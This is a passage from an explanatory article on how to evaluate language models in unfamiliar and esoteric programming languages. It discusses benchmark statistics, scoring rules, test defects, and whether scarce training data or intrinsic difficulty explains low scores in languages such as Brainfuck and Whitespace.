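A score in one language is therefore weak evidence of a model's general ability. The models' ranking also changed from language to language. Ministral 3 8B solved 17 of the 30 GDScript tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 15, but in Verilog DeepSeek scored 68.0% and Ministral 35.3%. Agreement between the rankings in the 18 languages was 0.43, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

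The 77% includes the effects of tasks and checkers as well as language, because each language had its own tasks and checker. It also depends on which models the researchers chose. They left out the strongest closed models because of the cost and because companies change those models over time. In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and colleagues tested six agents on the same problems in four languages. The same calculation on their scores gives 66% for the agents and 20% for the languages, but those agents differed far more in ability than the DSL-Bench models did.

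Even there, one language could mislead, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied in Whitespace but were far apart in Brainfuck.

### What chance can explain

Custom-language tests are often small, since someone has to write and check every problem. Two calculations show how much uncertainty this leaves.

The first is for a model that solves 0 of 80 problems. If the results are independent, the earlier formula for the upper limit on a zero score gives

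p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

A model that solves none of the 80 problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 3.7%, or about three problems in 80, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. If some problems are harder than others, this limit still holds for the average rate.

This limit allows only for chance, not for a single mistake that ruins every program, like the visible characters in many of the Whitespace programs that scored 0 of 80 in EsoLang-Bench. The 80 failures are then closer to one failure repeated 80 times, and a small change in the set-up could raise the score far above 3.7%.

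The second calculation compares two scores on the same problems. In the Anka experiment, the model solved all ten multi-step tasks in Anka and six of them in Python. The six tasks that it solved in both languages give no information about which language is easier for it, which leaves four tasks, all in Anka's favour. If neither language were easier, each of the four would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The probability that all four favour the same language is

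2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

Under an exact two-sided sign test, a gap of 40 percentage points would arise by chance one time in eight, so it misses the usual 5% threshold. Six differences in the same direction would meet the threshold, with a probability of 0.031. Missing it doesn't show that the languages are equally easy.

Al Mazrouei's test used ten attempts at each of ten tasks, or 100 attempts per language. These are not 100 independent results, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. More attempts at the same ten tasks would improve the estimate for those tasks but give hardly any information about others.

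Researchers often give a margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of problems. When the score is 0% or 100%, this formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

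One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval, which Sharma and colleagues used for their agents. For Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems, it runs from 70% to 87%. For an agent that solved all 80, it runs from 95.4% to 100%.

The Wilson interval also assumes independent results. Sharma and colleagues calculate one for each agent's total over four languages, treating the same 80 problems attempted in each language as 320 independent results. But an agent that finds a problem hard in one language may find it hard in the others. Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual intervals are too narrow when questions come in related groups like this.

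### One attempt or several

A model's answer can change each time it tries a task, so scoring requires a rule for combining attempts. The table gives the probability that a model gets credit for a task under each of four rules, assuming its attempts are independent.

| Rule | Right 20% of the time | Right 60% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 60% | 90% |
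| At least one of three | 49% | 94% | 99.9% |
| All three | 1% | 22% | 73% |
| At least half of ten (Anka's rule) | 3% | 83% | over 99.9% |

The same model could therefore score 22% or 94% on tasks like these. Anka's rule pushes scores towards 0% or 100%, because a task the model gets right 60% of the time usually counts as solved.

The usual name for the "at least one" score is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If m out of n attempts are correct, then

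pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

The choice of rule has a large effect on the score. *SWE Atlas* gave coding agents three attempts at each task, and the share of tasks they solved every time was only a third to a half of the share they solved at least once. Counting a task as solved after at least one success is reasonable for a user who can test several programs and keep one that works, but a user without such tests needs the model to be right the first time.

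Repeated attempts can also show whether a low score was bad luck. Sharma and Chopra gave each model eight attempts at every EsoLang-Bench problem, with only the documentation to work from. With eight attempts instead of one, GPT-5.4 went from solving four problems (5.0%) to seven (8.8%) in Befunge-98, and from two to three in Brainfuck. Bad luck on a single attempt therefore explains very little of the gap between these scores and the models' Python scores.

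In the later agent experiment, the agent had three submissions per problem. After each failure, it learned how many of the hidden tests its program had passed and could use that result to improve the next submission, so the three submissions were not the same as pass@3.

### Mistakes in the test

A wrong expected answer can cause every model to fail a problem. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked SciCode, a set of research-level science problems that models solve in Python. It found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a correct program to fail. Most of these took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to spot.

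In one problem, two answers that differed only in sign were both valid under the task description, but the test accepted only one. Each SciCode problem also has several steps, and a model gets credit for the problem only if every step passes.

The researchers corrected the benchmark and tested twelve models on both versions. Scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and scores on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most whole problems on the original version but came sixth on the corrected one. Some corrections added missing information to the task descriptions, so the new problems are clearer as well as more fairly graded.

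Differences between library versions caused further false failures. Hu and colleagues ran every program with two versions of the scientific libraries and accepted it if it passed with either. This recovered seven to nine of the 287 steps for each model.

The interpreter for a custom language is another possible source of error. Suppose a bug makes `MUL` give 1 whenever one of its inputs is 0. The tester runs a correct reference program for n⁴ with n = 0, gets 1, and records 1 as the right output. A model's program that uses the same instructions also prints 1 and passes, so nobody notices the bug. But a model that has to predict the output from the specification correctly answers 0 and gets no credit. The tester could catch this by also calculating the expected outputs in Python.

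Testers can find other mistakes by running a reference program for every problem. In an audit of 138 tasks, *CodeAssay* (2026) found seven whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. Sharma and Chopra wrote reference solutions for most of their problems across the five languages. A problem without one might be impossible to solve within the interpreter's limits. The agents' later successes largely remove this doubt for four of the languages, but the agents didn't try Unlambda.

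### Scores near zero and near full marks

A problem that every model solves, or that every model fails, doesn't distinguish between them. No model got past the easiest level in the first EsoLang-Bench experiment, so the comparison between models rested on 20 problems per language. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only three of the five languages separated the models. The three DSL-Bench languages with zero scores don't separate the models either.

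When scores are near zero, a tester can get more information by adding easier problems or by reporting how many programs parse and run. Giving partial credit for each test case passed also helps, as long as the tester first checks how much credit a useless program would get.

When a model scores near full marks, the tester can add harder problems or take away help. On the corrected SciCode, GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of whole problems when the prompt included background notes written by experts, and 65.6% without them. Removing the notes also changes what the test measures, because the model then has to supply the scientific knowledge itself.

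The sign test shows how much the choice of problems matters. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved all 80 problems, so there are no differences to count. In Shakespeare, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 and Opus solved 70, so all ten differences favour GPT-5.4. If the results were independent, ten differences would all favour the same model by chance only about once in 500 tests. The results are not entirely independent, because the agents reused files.

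## Separating an unfamiliar language from a hard one

A model may fail in an unfamiliar language because it saw too little of it in training, or because the language makes even simple tasks long and error-prone. The second problem would remain however much of the language the model had seen. Both explanations are plausible in EsoLang-Bench, since Brainfuck is rare and a Brainfuck program that adds two integers can be 24,500 characters long.

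The models can solve nearly all the same problems in Python, but this baseline doesn't show whether they do worse in Brainfuck because it is unfamiliar or because it is hard. The models have less experience with Brainfuck, and it also lacks variables, functions and numbers above 255.

A more useful baseline would keep Python's syntax and take away its conveniences. The tester could supply a few Python functions that do what Brainfuck's commands do, and forbid everything else except `while` loops. The Brainfuck loop `[-<+>]`, which adds the number in one cell to the cell on its left, would then look like this:

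```python
while cell():
    down()
    left()
    up()
    right()
```

If a model does about as badly in this restricted Python as in Brainfuck, the difficulty of working on a tape probably explains most of its failures. If it does much better in the Python, Brainfuck's unfamiliar symbols are a more likely cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because readable names may help a model keep track of its place in the program and models have been trained on little Python in this style.

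### The case for scarce training data

Sharma and Chopra think leading models score in the single digits mainly because training data is scarce. In an appendix, they argue that difficulty alone doesn't push scores that low.

Part of their evidence is that AI systems succeed at much harder things. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. But these problems are hard because they require a new idea, while adding two numbers in Brainfuck only requires putting a great many symbols in the right order. AlphaEvolve also keeps testing the programs it generates and building on the best ones, whereas the models in EsoLang-Bench could revise each program only a few times.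 When GPT-5.4 could run its programs freely, it solved 319 of 320 problems in four of the same languages, although the languages were just as rare as before.

The appendix also mentions Rust, a language with less public code than Python in which models still do well. But Rust is more common than Brainfuck, and its variables and functions make it much easier to write. A rare language with an ordinary design would be a better comparison. Anka had no public code, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 95.8% in it after reading a short guide. In Cangjie, three models solved 40 to 59% of short problems after one search of the manual, without running any code. The tasks differ from those in EsoLang-Bench, but these scores are far above its 11.2%, so scarce data alone doesn't lead to near-zero scores.

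The last piece of evidence is an experiment in which models had to recognise convex (bowl-shaped) functions. Their scores fell gradually, from about 1.0 to 0.2, as the formulas went from 2 to 100 nested layers. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with what they describe as a sudden drop to zero at the medium level in Whitespace and Unlambda. But scores in those two languages hardly dropped, because the models had solved at most one problem in either language even at the easiest level.

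Brainfuck scores drop suddenly, but a success rate that declines gradually as programs get longer could produce that drop. The best model with limited feedback solved five of the 20 easiest problems, or 25%. Suppose those programs needed 100 instructions each and the programs at the next level needed 400. If errors are independent, the success rate at the next level would be 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, and the model would probably solve none of that level's 20 problems.

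Sharma and Chopra also point out that one of them solved most of the problems using the same documentation the models received. They conclude that models fail because the languages lie outside their training data. This doesn't follow, because the person could check programs in the interpreter while writing them, whereas the models could revise at most five times. A person's eventual success is also weak evidence of how laborious the language is.

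### What repository counts miss

If scarce data were the main cause, models should do best in the languages with the most public code. Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub repositories (projects) that carried each language's tag on 4 May 2026. The table lists their counts, the best scores with limited feedback, and the average scores of the six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested later.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score with limited feedback | Average of six agents |
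|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 83.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 47.5% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48.1% |

The order of the languages by number of repositories is almost unrelated to their order by score. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 0.1 for the limited-feedback scores and −0.4 for the agents. These figures are very uncertain with only four or five languages, but they don't support the scarcity explanation. The March version of the EsoLang-Bench paper describes a sharp boundary at about 200 repositories, below which models fail, but Befunge-98 is well below that number and has the best limited-feedback score.

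The counts are also poor measures of exposure. "Whitespace" is the ordinary word for blank space in text, so people use the tag for unrelated software. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists 100 with this tag. The two most popular are a version of Python that uses braces and a plug-in that highlights stray spaces in a text editor. Only about 20 of the 100 concern the programming language. If the 125 repositories on GitHub are a similar mix, about 25 are relevant.

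However, the count also leaves out some projects because tags are optional, and it counts a large collection of Whitespace interpreters, compilers and programs as one repository. Archibald (2023), in *20 Years of Whitespace*, puts the number of projects inspired by the language at over 350.

More code may exist outside GitHub. The Esolang wiki has example programs in Whitespace. AtCoder (2025), a Japanese programming-contest site, has instructions for setting up a Whitespace compiler, so contestants may have written solutions in the language. Witmans and Zaytsev (2023) mention "many implementations and programs" that researchers can use to test tools for changing existing code.

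Even an accurate count of projects wouldn't show how many programs a model has read. Many of the Whitespace projects are interpreters written in Python, C or Go, which reveal the language's rules but may contain few Whitespace programs. A developer who strips extra spaces from web pages before training would also destroy any Whitespace programs on them. A model can also be familiar with parts of other languages without having read programs in them, because Shakespeare programs consist of English sentences and Befunge-98 uses + and * in their usual sense.

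The score of zero on Whitespace may be due partly to the test's interpreter, which rejected any program with visible characters. But a more lenient interpreter might not have helped much. In the failed program that Sharma and Chopra present as typical, the model began with an English sentence. A standard interpreter would skip the letters but treat the spaces between the words as instructions, so the program would probably still fail. The agents could avoid the problem by using a script to produce the invisible characters.

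Sharma and colleagues are more cautious in their later paper, claiming only that the languages have far less public code than mainstream ones, not that they are new to the models.

### A matched pair of languages

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a firm causal claim would need a different experiment, using an artificial mini-language "with matched syntax complexity and varied training-time exposure". They don't work out the details, but one way is to build two equally hard languages, train a model on one, and then repeat the experiment with the languages swapped.

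The two languages need different rules, because training a model on one would otherwise teach it most of the other. One could use a stack, like the toy language in the first section, and the other a queue, where new numbers go to the back and operations take numbers from the front. Both can compute 2 × (3 + 4) in five instructions.

| Step | Stack language | Stack afterwards | Queue language | Queue afterwards |
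|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `PUSH 2` | 2 | `PUSH 3` | 3 |
| 2 | `PUSH 3` | 2, 3 | `PUSH 4` | 3, 4 |
| 3 | `PUSH 4` | 2, 3, 4 | `PUSH 2` | 3, 4, 2 |
| 4 | `ADD` | 2, 7 | `ADD` | 2, 7 |
| 5 | `MUL` | 14 | `MUL` | 14 |

Any formula of this kind takes the same number of instructions in both languages, one for each number and one for each operation, and only their order differs. In a real experiment, each language would have its own invented keywords, which should split into the same number of tokens. The designer would also have to match the loops and conditions.

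The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Generate equal numbers of training programs in the two languages, for the same tasks, and keep the test problems out of both sets.
2. Make three copies of one model. Train the first on the stack language and the second on the queue language. Give the third the same amount of ordinary code instead.
3. Test every copy in both languages, with the documentation in the prompt.
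4. Repeat the training with more and fewer programs, to see whether the scores follow the amount of exposure.

Suppose the three copies get the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Copy | Stack language | Queue language |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the stack language | 70% | 30% |
| Trained on the queue language | 40% | 60% |
| Trained on neither | 35% | 25% |

Exposure accounts for 30 of the 40 points between the first copy's scores on the two languages. Training on a language instead of its partner raises the score by 30 points in each case (from 40% to 70% for the stack language, and from 30% to 60% for the queue language). The other 10 points arise because the stack language is easier, despite the effort to match them. Averaged over the two copies, the score is 55% on the stack language and 45% on the queue language. A tester who trained only the first copy might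 attribute all 40 points to exposure.

The third copy, trained on the queue language, shows whether practice in one language also helps with the other. It scores 40% in the stack language, 5 points higher than the untrained copy's 35%.

To find out whether long programs are the problem, the tester also needs tasks of different lengths.

| Result | Cause it supports |
|---|---|
| The copy trained on a language does well at every length, and the others do badly even on short programs | Lack of exposure |
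| All copies do well on short programs and equally badly on long ones | Long, fragile programs |
| The trained copy does better than the others but also gets worse as programs grow | Both |

If a language is both unfamiliar and hard, the two effects on a model's success rate can't simply be added. Suppose training on the language raises the model's accuracy on each instruction from 99% to 99.5%, and errors are independent. The success rate then rises from 82% to 90% on 20-instruction programs and from 13% to 37% on 200-instruction programs, but stays below 1% on 1,000-instruction programs. The measured benefit of training therefore depends on program length, and a test that used only very long programs would wrongly suggest there was none.

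Chargeishvili in effect ran part of this experiment by training Qwen3-8B on FORM, the physics language. The share of tasks for which the model wrote a runnable program rose from zero to 76.2%. FORM was as hard as before, so the gain must have come from the training. Training a copy of the model on a second, matched language would have shown how much of the gain came from knowledge of FORM and how much from general practice at turning requests into programs.

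### Models trained on a fully known language

In their April 2026 study, Voigt and colleagues controlled everything their models saw in training, because they trained them from scratch on a small language of arithmetic formulas. Each training set in the main comparison below contained one million formulas from a list of about seven million, and each test set contained 1,000. A model was given 1,000 input-output pairs and answered with a formula, which counted as correct if it matched every pair.

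They measured the distance between two formulas in two ways. For behaviour, they calculated each formula's values at fixed points and rescaled the curve so that only its shape mattered. By this measure x and x + x are the same, since both give rising straight lines. For structure, they drew each formula as a tree and counted its small overlapping pieces, so formulas that shared many pieces were close together. In each case they compressed the result for each formula into 32 numbers and took the straight-line distance between the two sets.

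They used these distances to test two kinds of generalisation. In density generalisation, the training and test formulas cover the same range but in different proportions. In support generalisation, the test formulas lie outside the range of the training data.

The density test used three training sets. One spread its formulas evenly over different structures, another over different behaviours, and a third, mixed set varied both. A model was trained on each set and tested on formulas chosen in all three ways. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct.

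| Training set | Mixed test | Varied-behaviour test | Varied-structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Varied behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Voigt and colleagues report that more varied training data raised performance on unfamiliar test sets from about 10% to about 19%. The 10% is the score of the model trained on varied behaviour, which did worst outside its own kind of test. The improvement over the model trained on varied structure was smaller, for example from 13.2% to 18.9% on the varied-behaviour test. But the model trained on the more varied data scored well below the specialised model on that test, which reached 30.5%.

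All three training sets were the same size, so the differences come from which formulas they contained. This is another reason to distrust repository counts, because a hundred projects that all print "Hello, world" would prepare a model much less than a hundred different programs would.

For the support test, the researchers drew a boundary around the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of the full set. They trained models only on formulas inside the boundary, then tested them on new formulas from both sides. When the boundary was based on behaviour, the models scored 13.1% on both sides. When it was based on structure, they scored 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside, which is about 30% lower. The models could produce new kinds of curve from familiar structures, but had more trouble with new structures.

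Formulas outside the structural boundary might also be harder in themselves. Voigt and colleagues didn't train a model on formulas outside the boundary and test it on those inside, so they can't rule this out, but two of their other results make it less likely. The mixed model did as well on the varied-structure test, which contains more of the unusual structures, as on its own test. Models also solved roughly the same share of short and long formulas, although the longest had only six operations.

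A supplementary experiment shows how hard it is to change exposure alone. The main data contained many formulas that calculate the same thing, so a model could sometimes answer a test problem with an equivalent formula from its training data. When the researchers kept only the shortest formula for each behaviour, the best score fell from about 30% to about 2%. They attribute this to the loss of the equivalent formulas. But the new training set was also ten times smaller, and the test was probably harder, because simple behaviours that many formulas share now appeared only once.

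### From small models to large ones

The largest model in this study has eight layers and represents each token with 384 numbers, so it has about 14 million parameters by a common rule of thumb (12 × 8 × 384²). Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, has several hundred times as many. Each training run took between 2 and 24 hours on one graphics processor.

The task also differs from a custom-language test. The small models worked out formulas from numbers, with no documentation to read and no chain of thought before the answer. They had never learned another programming language, so they had no Python methods to translate. Because they had seen a million programs in the language, they made syntax errors in only about 20 to 26 of every 1,000 test cases, whereas the large models mostly failed at the syntax in Whitespace.

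Larger versions of the small models did better, but each further gain of the same size took several times as much computing power as the last. Neither increasing the models' size nor giving them ten attempts closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures. This trend can't safely be extended from eight-layer models to a leading commercial model. Voigt and colleagues suggest that large models score highly on coding tests because their training data is so vast that almost any problem resembles something in it. This is reasonable, but they tested no large model, and nobody outside the companies can measure how closely the problems resemble the training data.

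The percentages therefore don't carry over to large models, but researchers can test whether the finding about structure does. If it does, large models should do worse when a custom language requires programs with an unfamiliar structure than when it requires familiar structures to produce unfamiliar results. The tester would have to make the model write the language directly, because an agent that generates Brainfuck from Python can work with familiar Python structures and let its generator produce the unfamiliar ones.

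A sensible next step would be to run the matched-language experiment on an open-weight model of a few billion parameters. Such a model already knows Python and can read documentation, unlike the models Voigt and colleagues trained. Researchers usually can't inspect all of its original training data, but if they invent both languages after that training has finished, they can control how much of each language the model sees. The additional training would be short, since Chargeishvili's longest training run on FORM took about 35 minutes.
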